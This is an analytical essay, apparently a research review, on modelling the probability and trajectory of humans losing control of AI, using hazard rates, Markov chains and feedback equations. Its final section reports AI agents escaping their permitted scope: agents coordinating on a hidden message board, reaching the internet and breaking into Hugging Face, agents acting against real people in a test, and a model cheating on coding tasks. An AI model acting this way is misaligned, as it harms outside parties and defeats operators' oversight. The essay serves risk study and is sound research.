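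The rough formula shows the separate effects of onset and recovery, which a single hazard hides. Halving the onset probability always halves h. Doubling the recovery rate is almost as good in the example above, where it cuts h from a/5 to a/9, but it reduces h only slightly if recovery was very unlikely to begin with.

As with any hazard that never dwindles, constant rates make permanent loss certain eventually, however good humans are at recovering. A modeller who thinks lasting safety is possible has to let the rates fall over time, or add a second absorbing state in which human control is secure. If humans in control reach that state with probability u each year, the chance that they ever lose control for good is

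ap / [ap + u(r + p)]

which equals h/(h + u), a race between permanent loss and permanent safety.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted an absorbing Markov chain on a much smaller scale, to AI agents doing office and computing tasks. They used five risk levels. The last, a violation such as emailing confidential data to outsiders, is absorbing. They estimated the transition matrix by counting 2,375 steps in 285 logs.

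They then applied a standard result for such chains. If Q is the part of the matrix that covers the non-absorbing states and I is the identity matrix, then

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

gives the expected number of periods in each state before absorption. For the three-state chain above, humans who start in control can expect (r + p)/(ap) years in control and 1/p years without it before the loss is final. The second figure doesn't depend on r. Faster recovery spreads the same expected number of bad years over more episodes and a longer history.

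Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain implies that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. They attribute this to the design choice that an agent's record of the data it has seen and the tools it has used can only grow. But a violation would still be certain if agents could return to safer levels, for the same reason as in the three-state chain. Only 4% of the runs on system administration tasks ended in a violation, because the tasks usually ended first. The probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is the more useful output, and Dhodapkar and Pishori built their monitor on it.

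A Markov chain is memoryless: the next transition depends only on the current state, not on how long the system has been there or how it arrived. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this assumption and rejected it. The current risk level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%. They kept the simpler chain because the extra memory did not improve their alarm, which caught 94.7% of violations either way.

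Their data also show that pooling different cases can mislead. In the pooled chain, agents at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% for agents at the "critical" level. Mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, and every one of those runs ended in a violation. The anomaly disappeared when Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each type of task. A chain modeling human control could mislead in the same way if it pooled very different countries or decades.

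For human control the memoryless assumption is hard to believe. It gives a loss that began last year and one that began forty years ago the same chance of ending next year, although after forty years few people would remember how to run things themselves. A semi-Markov model relaxes this by letting the rates depend on d, the number of years since the loss began. The chance that a loss becomes permanent is then

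q = Σ p(d) × [1 − r(1) − p(1)] × … × [1 − r(d − 1) − p(d − 1)]

where the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the bracketed terms give the chance that the loss is still unresolved when year d begins. A cheaper alternative is to split the state in two, such as "lost within the past five years" and "lost for longer", and give each its own rates. The result is still a Markov chain, so the matrix arithmetic continues to work.

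The model also needs a direct path from control to permanent loss, because a sudden takeover can skip the recoverable state. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes a general chain for AI failures, with states such as normal operation, partial failure, major failure and repair. Replacing a human step with AI might make partial failures rarer but add a direct jump from normal operation to major failure. Perrier applies the wider framework to a delivery business, not to human control, but a model of human control can include the same kind of jump. If b is the yearly chance of going straight from control to permanent loss, the hazard becomes roughly b + ap/(r + p), and better recovery cannot reduce b.

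### Feedback between skill and dependence

In a Markov chain, the modeler has to supply the recovery rate. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can recover from a loss of control caused by AI only if they have systems, from individuals up to humanity as a whole, that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. If those systems decay while AI does the work, the recovery rate should fall. Differential equations can describe that decay.

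*The enrichment paradox* has two of them:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The symbols mean:

- H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI;
- K is the capability of AI on the same scale;
- α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting;
- ε is a small allowance for learning from scratch;
- γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between AI's ability and their own, and δ is the strength of peer pressure to delegate.

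In the first equation, people learn in proportion to the skill they already have, the room left for improvement and the share of tasks they still do themselves. They forget in proportion to their skill and the share of tasks they delegate. In the second equation, delegation spreads when AI is better than people and when others are delegating.

If ε is zero, both terms of the first equation contain the factor H, so zero capability is strictly absorbing, and even banning AI entirely cannot restore it. If ε is 0.01, as in the paper's main version, capability recovers at an initial rate of αε once people stop delegating. The paper's supplement gives the time to reach half of full capability as about 2,000 time units, but solving the equation with the same values gives about 92. The main text reports a recovery time of 77.8, which is much closer to 92. Regaining the first tenth of capability takes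 more than half of the 92 units, because people learn more slowly when they have less capability.

The irreversibility comes from the form of the learning term. The next table keeps α at 0.05, removes all AI and varies only that term. In the last row, which is not from the paper, people can learn equally well no matter how much they already know, perhaps from books or recordings.

| Learning term | Time from zero to half of full capability |
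|---|---|
| αH(1 − H)(1 − D) | Never |
| α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) | About 92 units |
| α(1 − H)(1 − D) | About 14 units |

A skill that passes only from master to apprentice might fit the first row, and a skill with good manuals might fit the last. A modeller who can't choose between them should report results for each, because the choice determines whether the loss is permanent in the model.

The second equation separately makes full delegation permanent, because both of its terms contain D(1 − D), which is zero when D = 1. Before that point, delegation falls only if humans outperform AI by enough to overcome peer pressure. The model doesn't include people delegating less because they have noticed the harm. As a result, the state with no human capability and full delegation is stable for all positive parameter values.

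Full human capability with no delegation is also stable as long as K is below 1, so the outcome depends on where a society starts. With the paper's baseline rates and K = 0.85, the tipping point of the two equations is at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. This means a society that had kept 94% of its capability and delegated 9% of its tasks would already be on the edge of collapse, which seems too pessimistic to take literally. The paper's headline threshold for K, also about 0.85, comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation between them. In the equations, the safe state doesn't disappear until K reaches 1.

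Some of the parameters come from data. The paper fits the forgetting rate β to four cases, including students whose unassisted exam scores were 17% lower after four sessions with GPT-4, and endoscopists who detected 21% fewer growths after 12 weeks with AI. Each fit adjusts one parameter to match one observation, so none of them tests the equation.

A better test fits the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close (R² = 0.946) and gives α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. At that value of α, the learning rate, capability takes about 350 time units to recover from zero to half instead of 92, or 120 to 570 across the confidence interval for α. If the units are years, as the dates of the data suggest, recovery would take centuries. But the scores don't establish that internet use caused the changes, and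 no country came close to zero capability. According to the paper, the evidence supports its decay rates but not its threshold or tipping behaviour.

A different equation for dependence gives the opposite picture of recovery. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes from one round to the next. Writing R for the share of behaviour that follows the advice, the rule is

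R(next) = (1 − d)R + c(1 − R)

where c is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and d is how fast it fades. If the messages stop building reliance, R shrinks by the same fraction every round, so the absolute fall is largest when the person is most dependent. In *The enrichment paradox*, people with the least skill relearn most slowly. Both could be right, since deferring is a habit and running a power grid is a skill. Regaining independence doesn't undo everything, however. The paper finds that neither limiting the adviser's influence nor resetting its memory recovers the value it has already steered away.

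Feedback equations of this kind produce one path from each starting point and don't give its probability, so they work best alongside a Markov chain. For example, the yearly chance of recovery could be r₀H, which falls as people lose capability. The share of losses that become permanent is then p/(p + r₀H). If r₀ = 4p, this share is one in five at full capability (H = 1) and five in nine at H = 0.2.

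### Rules for choosing

A loss of control counts as discrete if informed people would agree on its date to within one time step of the model. In a model with yearly steps, a sudden takeover is discrete, so a hazard rate or a Markov chain is enough to represent it. A decline over decades needs continuous equations because people would not agree on its date that closely, and any discrete states should be derived from the equations' output.

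A single hazard is enough if the modeller can defend a recovery rate of zero, or if losses begin and end within one time step and do no lasting damage. Otherwise the model needs at least the three-state chain. If only permanent loss matters, the rough formula needs just the onset probability and the ratio of r to p, so it is easier to ask experts what fraction of losses would become permanent than to ask for two separate rates. Estimating how long humans would go without control requires both rates.

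Past losses of control can raise or lower later rates. A contained failure might lead to strict regulation, as Carlsmith expects, or leave institutions too weak to handle the next one. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, regular AI outages raise people's average capability by forcing them to practise. With K at 0.9, it settles at 0.127 if AI never fails and 0.346 if AI is unavailable a quarter of the time. The simplest way to include such effects is to add a state, "in control after an earlier loss", with its own onset probability. If every incident has a small effect that accumulates, a feedback equation fits better.

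Shared causes matter whenever the model covers more than one AI system. Suppose that ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6% and the chance that all ten fail is negligible. If all ten run on the same underlying model and fail together, both chances are 1%. Years with an incident become rarer, but no working system is left to help with recovery, so r should fall as well. Perrier handles the cases in between with a copula, a function C that joins separate distributions into a joint one:

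F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each of the distributions F₁ to Fₙ describes one system on its own, for instance the time until it fails, and C describes how strongly the systems' failures are linked. The modeller can estimate each distribution from that system's record, but has to estimate C from joint failures, which are much rarer, or from knowledge of what the systems have in common.

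## A worked example: one probability, different trajectories

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a 5.4% probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070, found by multiplying the probabilities of its first five premises. Suppose this is the correct total probability for the 44 years from 2027 to 2070. The three models below all produce this total, but they differ on when humans lose control, how often, and whether they can regain it. Their rates are invented to illustrate the models' structure and are not forecasts.

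### Three models with the same total

Each model starts with humans in control at the beginning of 2027 and moves in yearly steps.

- In model A, permanent loss strikes directly, with the same probability every year.
- In model B, humans who are in control have a 2% chance of losing it each year. Once they have lost it, they have a 45% chance each year of recovering and a 3.33% chance of losing it for good.
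- In model C, permanent loss strikes directly, as in A, but only from 2027 to 2035. After that there is no risk.

The rates for A and C come from running the survival formula backwards. The product of the five premises is 5.408% before rounding, so humans have a 94.592% chance of getting through the whole period. Spreading that evenly over 44 years or nine gives the yearly probability:

A: 1 − 0.94592^(1/44) = 0.126%

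C: 1 − 0.94592^(1/9) = 0.616%

B has to be worked out one year at a time. At the end of 2027, there is a 2% chance that humans have lost control. During 2028, 45% of that 2% recovers, 3.33% of it becomes permanent and the rest stays where it is, while 2% of the other 98% loses control for the first time. Repeating the calculation gives these probabilities:

| End of year | In control | Lost but recoverable | Lost for good |
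|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 98.00% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 2028 | 96.94% | 2.99% | 0.07% |
| 2029 | 96.35% | 3.49% | 0.17% |
| 2035 | 95.13% | 3.94% | 0.93% |
| 2070 | 90.81% | 3.77% | 5.42% |

The exact Markov formula also gives 5.42%. The rough formula, which multiplies the onset probability by the share of losses that become permanent, gives 5.9%. The error of about half a percentage point is small compared with the uncertainty in any real estimate of these rates.

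### Differences behind the same total

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss by the end of 2070 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| At least one loss of control by then | 5.4% | 59% | 5.4% |
| Humans without control at the end of 2070 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| Permanent loss by the end of 2035 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Permanent loss from 2036 to 2070, if humans are in control at the end of 2035 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
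| Expected years without control, 2027 to 2070 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The second row comes from the onset probability alone: 1 − 0.98⁴⁴ = 58.9%. In B, humans will more likely than not lose control at some point before 2071, and each loss lasts about two years on average. In A and C, they have a 95% chance of never losing control.

The expected years without control in B include years when the loss is recoverable and years after it becomes permanent. Each year that begins with control lost but recoverable carries a 3.33% chance of permanent loss, and B has no other route to permanent loss. The expected number of such years is therefore the total probability of permanent loss, 0.0542, divided by 0.0333, which is 1.63. The expected number of years after a permanent loss is the sum of the probabilities, for each year, that humans have already lost control for good when the year starts. This sum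 is 1.12, so the total is 2.75 years.

All the expected years in A and C follow a permanent loss. C has more of them than A because its losses come earlier, leaving more of the period to run. These figures exclude the years after 2070, when a permanent loss would continue.

### When to spend

Suppose a safety programme halves the yearly chance of losing control for as long as it runs. In A and C, this means halving the chance of direct permanent loss. The next table gives the probability of permanent loss by the end of 2070.

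| Years in which the programme runs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2027 to 2035 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 2036 to 2070 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 2027 to 2070 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

In A, each year of the programme removes about 0.06 percentage points of risk, whenever it runs. In C, each of the first nine years removes about 0.3 points and later years remove nothing. A government that could fund only nine years should start at once if it believes C, but it loses little by waiting for a cheaper or better programme if it believes A.

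Preparation time matters for the same reason. If the programme takes five years to set up and has no effect until 2032, the total with a permanent programme rises from 2.7% to 3.0% in A, and from 2.7% to 4.2% in C. Research that needs a decade to produce anything useful would have some value in A and none in C.

Many alarmed researchers now expect a trajectory shaped like C, but with a higher rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who used to place the most extreme dangers about a decade away now place them in the next few years. Someone persuaded by them should favour measures that work quickly, even if those measures are less effective in the long term.

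Spending before the risk peaks can be better than spending during the peak. For the 18-month scenario, in which most of the hazard comes near the end, Gan calculates the value of pausing AI development for a month at different points. Writing R for the cumulative hazard still to come, m for the rate at which safety research reduces later hazards, and w for the monthly hazard of keeping the current systems running, the value of a short pause is

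v = mR − w

At the start, R is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so each month of pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. By month 15.9, pausing adds to the cumulative hazard, because the current systems are already dangerous and new knowledge can reduce only the little hazard that remains. This result is the opposite of the simple advice to act when the danger is greatest.

That result depends on early research staying useful. Gan also considers a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start and 75% without a pause.

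The trajectory also affects what delaying the technology would achieve. Like Gan's model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come with a single transition. A behaves like a state risk, and C is close to a step risk spread over nine years. If the dangerous systems arrived in 2037 instead of 2027, with the same yearly rates after arrival, the risk by 2070 would fall to 4.2% in A but stay at 5.4% in C, because C's whole dangerous period would still end before 2070. A's improvement is partly an artefact of the 2070 cutoff, since its hazard continues afterwards. In either model, a delay helps more if people use the time to lower the rates.

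### Recovery against prevention

The effect of a policy that speeds up recovery depends on the model. Raising B's recovery rate from 45% to 90% a year lowers its total from 5.4% to 3.0%. The same policy has no effect in A or C, because neither has a state from which humans can recover. The next table compares this policy with halving B's onset probability.

| Change to B | Permanent loss by 2070 | At least one loss by 2070 | Expected years without control |
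|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 59% | 2.8 |
| Recovery rate rises from 45% to 90% | 3.0% | 59% | 1.5 |
| Onset probability falls from 2% to 1% | 2.8% | 36% | 1.4 |

The two policies are almost equally good at preventing permanent loss and shortening the time without control. They differ in how often humans lose control. Prevention is clearly better if most of the harm comes at the onset, for example because a rogue system begins by disabling hospitals, but faster recovery does nearly as much good if the harm builds up each month.

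*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing catastrophes, responding before they become global, and being resilient enough to survive those that do. The risk of extinction is the product of the chances that a disaster gets through each layer, so halving any one of these chances halves the risk, which is a good argument for investing in more than one layer. Similarly, doubling the recovery rate in B nearly halves the share of losses that become permanent, from 6.9% to 3.6%.

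The argument fails for disasters that bypass a layer, as a sudden permanent takeover would. Someone who considers A and B equally likely would expect the faster recovery rate to lower the total only to 4.2%, while halving the chance of losing control would lower it to 2.8%. If prevention and faster recovery cost about the same, prevention is the safer choice when nobody knows whether recovery is possible.

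Recovery measures, such as making hospitals able to operate through any computer failure, can have benefits even if humans never lose control of AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for policies with low costs, or clear benefits, even if the dangers of automated AI research turn out to be unlikely. Their paper, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, includes technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruptions as one of seven areas for action. A total of 5.4% doesn't help decide how much of a budget should go to such measures.

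### What a quiet decade teaches

If humans keep control without interruption until the end of 2035, they are then safe if C is right, but still face a 4.3% risk of permanent loss by 2070 if A or B is right. That risk is only about a fifth lower than in 2027, and it is lower only because fewer years remain until 2070.

The quiet years themselves do little to show which model is right. A forecaster who began with equal credence in all three would compare how likely each one made this outcome:

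| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in 2027 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of no loss of control by the end of 2035 | 98.9% | 83.4% | 94.6% |
| Credence after observing none | 35.7% | 30.1% | 34.2% |

The forecaster's estimate of permanent loss by 2070 falls from 5.4% to 2.8%, mostly because there is still about a one-in-three chance that C is right and the danger has passed. Someone who had assumed C from the start would lower the estimate to zero and might close the safety programme, even though the evidence was even more likely under A.

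A temporary loss of control would be far more informative. If humans lost control in 2031 and regained it in 2033, A and C would be wrong, because neither allows recovery. The forecaster would then be certain of B and would put the remaining risk at the end of 2035 at 4.3%, compared with 2.8% after nine quiet years. Within B, the incident does not affect later risk, because the chain's future depends only on its current state. The forecaster's estimate is higher only because the incident rules out the possibility that the danger is over.

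If the loss were still continuing at the end of 2035, the risk in B would be 10.6%. A useful forecast therefore has to account for the current state of control as well as the date. Real evidence would be harder to interpret than in this example, because the true process might be none of the three and AI systems might conceal their failures.

### Cumulative risk and risk per period

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about much longer periods. Thorstad (2023) says in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that researchers often mistakenly study cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. He was also one of Carlsmith's reviewers.

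One of Thorstad's examples comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years, with room for 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. That reduction has to apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which makes it much more demanding than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be no more than about 2 in a million. Many of the estimates Thorstad cites put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the reduction requires cutting the risk per century by a factor of roughly 100,000.

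His other objection is that people alive today can't control most of the cumulative risk. They can make this century safer, but each later generation would have to make its own sacrifices, and nobody today can force it to. The same problem arises within 44 years. In A, about 80% of the hazard falls after 2035. A government that promised in 2027 to halve the risk by 2070 would be promising on behalf of perhaps ten successors, and its own nine years of effort would lower the total by only half a percentage point.

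Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much the value of acting now depends on the path of risk over time. It shows that if every century has the same value and the same risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, the same cut is worth 20 centuries, or 200 times as much. Trajectory C is a time of perils that lasts nine years, while trajectory A has a constant risk.

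Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis has enough support. A reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that nobody needs to be confident in it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that it would get there if it avoided today's danger. Those doubts divide the value of preventing the danger by 100, but the result is still enormous if the future could be large enough. The reply is right that a modeller should average over possible paths of risk instead of assuming a constant rate. But the two 10% figures are only suppositions, and a large possible benefit doesn't make them better supported. On either view, it is sound to follow Thorstad's advice and state the risk for the period that people can influence.

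Regulators would face this problem if they tried to turn a total into a monthly limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover with safeguards in place at 40%, and converts this to an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. A 40% total is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95% per company per month over 18 months. If the safeguards stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would correspond to only 0.57%. Regulators would therefore need to know how long the dangerous period lasts before they could derive a limit from the total.

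The average is also a poor guide to the risk in any particular month. The AI Futures Project expects that the early stages might carry less risk than the later ones, so it says the maximum for a single month would have to be higher than 1%. A company that stayed just below that maximum every month could then exceed the 40% total. A regulator who cares about both would need a monthly cap and a cap on the total risk over the whole period.

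### Why the total cannot identify the rates

All three rows below give a 5.4% chance of permanent loss by 2070. A and C show that the timing can differ when the total is the same, and B shows that the amount of recovery can differ too. B's rates are one of infinitely many sets that would give this total.

| Onset per year | Recovery per year | Permanence per year | At least one loss by 2070 | Expected years of recoverable loss |
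|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.4% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 45% | 3.33% | 59% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.31% | 99% | 4.1 |

In the first row, losses of control are rare but last about seven years on average. In the last row, humans lose control roughly once a decade and usually regain it within a year. The total gives one equation and the model has three unknown rates, so a modeller can choose two of them, within limits, and solve for the third. A more precise total, such as exactly 5.408%, would leave just as many possibilities.

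Asking experts for a second total, for an earlier date, would distinguish some models but not others. By the end of 2035, the probability of permanent loss is 5.4% in C and 1.1% in A, so experts' estimates for that date would show which of the two they had in mind. The probability in B is 0.9%, and no forecaster can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to tell A and B apart. Distinguishing those two requires asking about temporary losses.

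If the rates are constant, three answers are enough to identify B. The chance of at least one loss of control by 2070 gives the onset probability. The average length of a recoverable loss, 2.07 years, gives the sum of the other two rates, 1 / 2.07 = 48.3%. The total probability of permanent loss then determines how that sum splits between recovery and permanence. If the rates change over time, the modeller needs answers for several dates, or an assumption about how the rates change.

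Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that even if a catastrophe were almost certain to lead to a permanent endpoint, the total risk need not be high. A low total could mean that catastrophes are unlikely, or that they are common but humans are good at recovering, and these two cases call for different preparations.

### When the single probability is enough

If a loss of control would be fast and irreversible, which is close to what Soares expects, the modeller can leave out recovery. B is then irrelevant, and no policy can work by improving the recovery rate. But the timing could still be that of A or C, so a single probability is enough only if the decision doesn't depend on timing.

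The trajectory doesn't matter if people decide once for the whole period and know how each option would change the total probability. For example, a foundation might be choosing in 2027 whether to endow a permanent institute for AI safety or one for pandemic prevention. If it can't change its mind later and cares only about whether each disaster happens by 2070, it needs the total probability of each disaster by then and an estimate of how much each institute would lower those totals. A yearly curve might help the foundation make these estimates, but it wouldn't need the curve after that.

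Timing also drops out if every option scales every rate alike. If an option multiplies the hazard of permanent loss by k in every year, and P is the original total, the new total is

1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

With P = 5.4% and k = ½, this is 2.7% in both A and C. Halving all three of B's rates gives a similar figure, 2.6%, because losses then happen half as often and the same share of them eventually becomes permanent. A government comparing options of this kind would rank them in the same order under any of the three models.

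Few real policies have such uniform effects. Emergency shutdown plans mainly affect recovery, and a temporary pause affects particular years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, caused by a single event, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society. A single probability suits the decisive kind better. For the accumulative kind, the paper recommends monitoring how incidents add up across systems, which is useful only if people can change course based on what they find.

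## Estimating rates from AI agent logs and incident reports

The worked example used invented rates. The closest thing to real data on losing and regaining control comes from individual AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all reported agents acting outside the limits their operators had set, and published some of the counts and dates a modeller would need to estimate rates.

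### What a log has to record

A modeller estimates an onset rate by dividing the number of losses of control by the exposure, meaning the time agents spent running or the number of attempts they made. This requires records of uneventful runs as well as bad ones. A recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the total time spent out of control, so estimating it requires the dates on which each loss began and ended.

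Runs also end for other reasons. An agent that completes its task on the second attempt can't go out of bounds on the third. If an agent instead uses up the attempts its operators allow, its record is censored, because it might have gone out of bounds on the next attempt.

In the following invented log, operators run an agent 100 times on a difficult task and allow three attempts per run. In a safe stop, the agent reports that it can't do the task or hands it to a human, and takes no further action. An escape is an action that takes effect outside the permitted scope.

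| Attempt | Runs still going | Completed | Safe stop | Escape | Out-of-scope attempt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 54 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The agent escaped in nine runs, so a summary would give an escape rate of 9%. But the hazard, the share of runs still going in which the agent escaped, rose from 1% on the first attempt to 4% on the second and 9.3% (5 out of 54) on the third. A longer budget would therefore be more dangerous than the 9% rate implies. Counting the blocked tries as well shows that the hazard rose because the agent tried to leave its scope more often, in 2%, 8% and then 18.5% of the runs still going. The barriers stopped half of these tries each time.

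Forty runs were still going when the budget ran out, so nobody knows how a fourth attempt would have ended. If the operators published only totals, and counted those 40 runs and the 14 safe stops as 54 "failures", a reader couldn't calculate any of the later hazards or the number of runs that had reached the third attempt.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. The activity logs could fill in most of the table, provided they record how the environment responded to each attempt.

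### Bouke's competing-hazards model

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this kind of log. On each attempt, a run ends in authorised completion with probability s, in a safe stop with probability g or in an escape with probability e. Otherwise it continues. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds a fourth ending, with probability d. Any action aimed at something outside the permitted scope counts as an out-of-scope attempt, whatever the agent intended.

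The escape hazard is a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets it take effect. Halving either one halves e. Developers mostly influence a, through training and instructions, and operators mostly influence b, through permissions and isolation. But the environment also affects a, because an agent that meets a barrier may give up or try harder.

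Two of the studies that Bouke examined show why it matters to separate attempts from completed violations. In one, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In the other, they attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and carried them out in three (12%). Someone who saw only the completed violations would think the first group of agents far more dangerous, although the second group tried slightly more often.

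The probability of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = Σ eₜ × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over attempts t = 1 to K, and h is the total chance of the run ending on a given attempt. This is the competing-risks formula with attempts in place of years. With constant hazards it simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Bouke gives an example with ten attempts, in which runs can end only in escape or completion and the two are equally likely. If one agent has a 1% chance of each outcome per attempt, its probability of escape is 9.15%. If another has a 10% chance of each, its probability of escape is 44.6%. Given unlimited attempts, both agents would escape half the time. They differ after ten attempts because 82% of the first agent's runs are still unfinished, compared with 11% of the second's. The ratio of escapes to completions is therefore not enough to predict the probability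 of escape within a fixed number of attempts.

An operator can also solve the formula for the largest acceptable budget of attempts. With a 5% limit on the probability of escape, the first agent could have five attempts and the second none. But hazards may change if the agent knows how many attempts it has left, so an estimate from a budget of ten may not hold for a budget of 100.

Safe stopping matters most when the task is impossible. The probability of eventual escape is then e/(e + g + d), where e, g and d are the chances of escape, safe stopping and shutdown by a monitor on each attempt. If e is 2% and the agent never stops or gets shut down, it is certain to escape eventually. Adding an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt lowers the probability to 20%. In a benchmark of contradictory coding tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Bouke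 thinks this is consistent with a higher g, but notes that the new option may also have reduced the model's tendency to cheat.

Escape is an absorbing state in the model, so the model omits anything that happens afterwards. An agent might realise what it has done and stop, or its operators might regain control, but the model would record the same escape. Bouke suggests extending the model with a way out of the escape state and adding a log field for any later detection, stop or recovery. Safe stops aren't always final either. In a benchmark of search agents, further searching overturned between 20% and 67% of initially correct refusals. For the three-state chain for human control, Bouke's model could help estimate an onset probability for agents, but not a recovery or permanence rate.

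### What the audit found

Bouke then checked whether published evidence was good enough to estimate these hazards, using 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations (tests of agent behaviour) from January 2025 to September 2026. Twelve of the incidents happened during evaluations and only one in ordinary deployment. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's action took effect outside its scope. Thirteen reports stated that the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five didn't mention stopping. In six incidents, the agent could not have completed its task within its limits, and in nine it was unclear from the report whether it could have.

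In 19 incidents, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. This suggests a high b, but the reports aren't enough to estimate it, because people write them after an attempt succeeds and rarely count failed attempts.

The best-documented incident began during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared information on an improvised message board, gained access to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

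(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The factor of 47 compares hazards per task. Agents probably made more attempts on the tasks they couldn't solve, and if so, the hazards per attempt differ by less.

The evaluations rarely recorded everything the model needs:

| What the evaluation recorded or released | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
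| Safe stopping as a full outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these outcomes in full | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Step-by-step records, at least in part | 26 |
| Every field needed for the full model | 0 |

In 79 evaluations, the published results did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. In 90 evaluations, they did not report whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, and a hazard per tool call can't be compared with a hazard per minute.

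The evaluation that came closest to meeting the standard tested the effect of reasoning effort in 840 runs. It recorded blocked attempts and exhausted budgets, but not safe stops. It found no unauthorised tool calls at either low or maximum effort, whereas participation in OpenAI's message board rose with effort, to about 7% at the highest setting. The two findings are compatible because the environment in the 840-run evaluation blocked every prohibited call, so b was zero and no violation could occur however often the agents tried.

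One auditor did most of the coding. When a second person recoded the 22 incidents without seeing the first answers, the two agreed 86% of the time on whether agents had coordinated, 77% on safe stopping and only 55% on whether the task was possible. For 50 of the evaluations, a third pass settled 550 answers, and only 231 of the final answers matched both earlier passes. The other 52 evaluations were coded by one person. The main conclusion is more robust than these figures suggest. Depending on which way all the doubtful answers are resolved, between 19 and 27 evaluations report both outcomes in full, and none reports every field. Other limitations are that Bouke designed both the model and the audit, and that most of the evaluations were not designed to estimate a hazard.

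### Counts and denominators

Some incident reports give the number of runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates are therefore 21% and 3%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11% to 35% and 0.5% to 15% if the runs were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't entirely independent: later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

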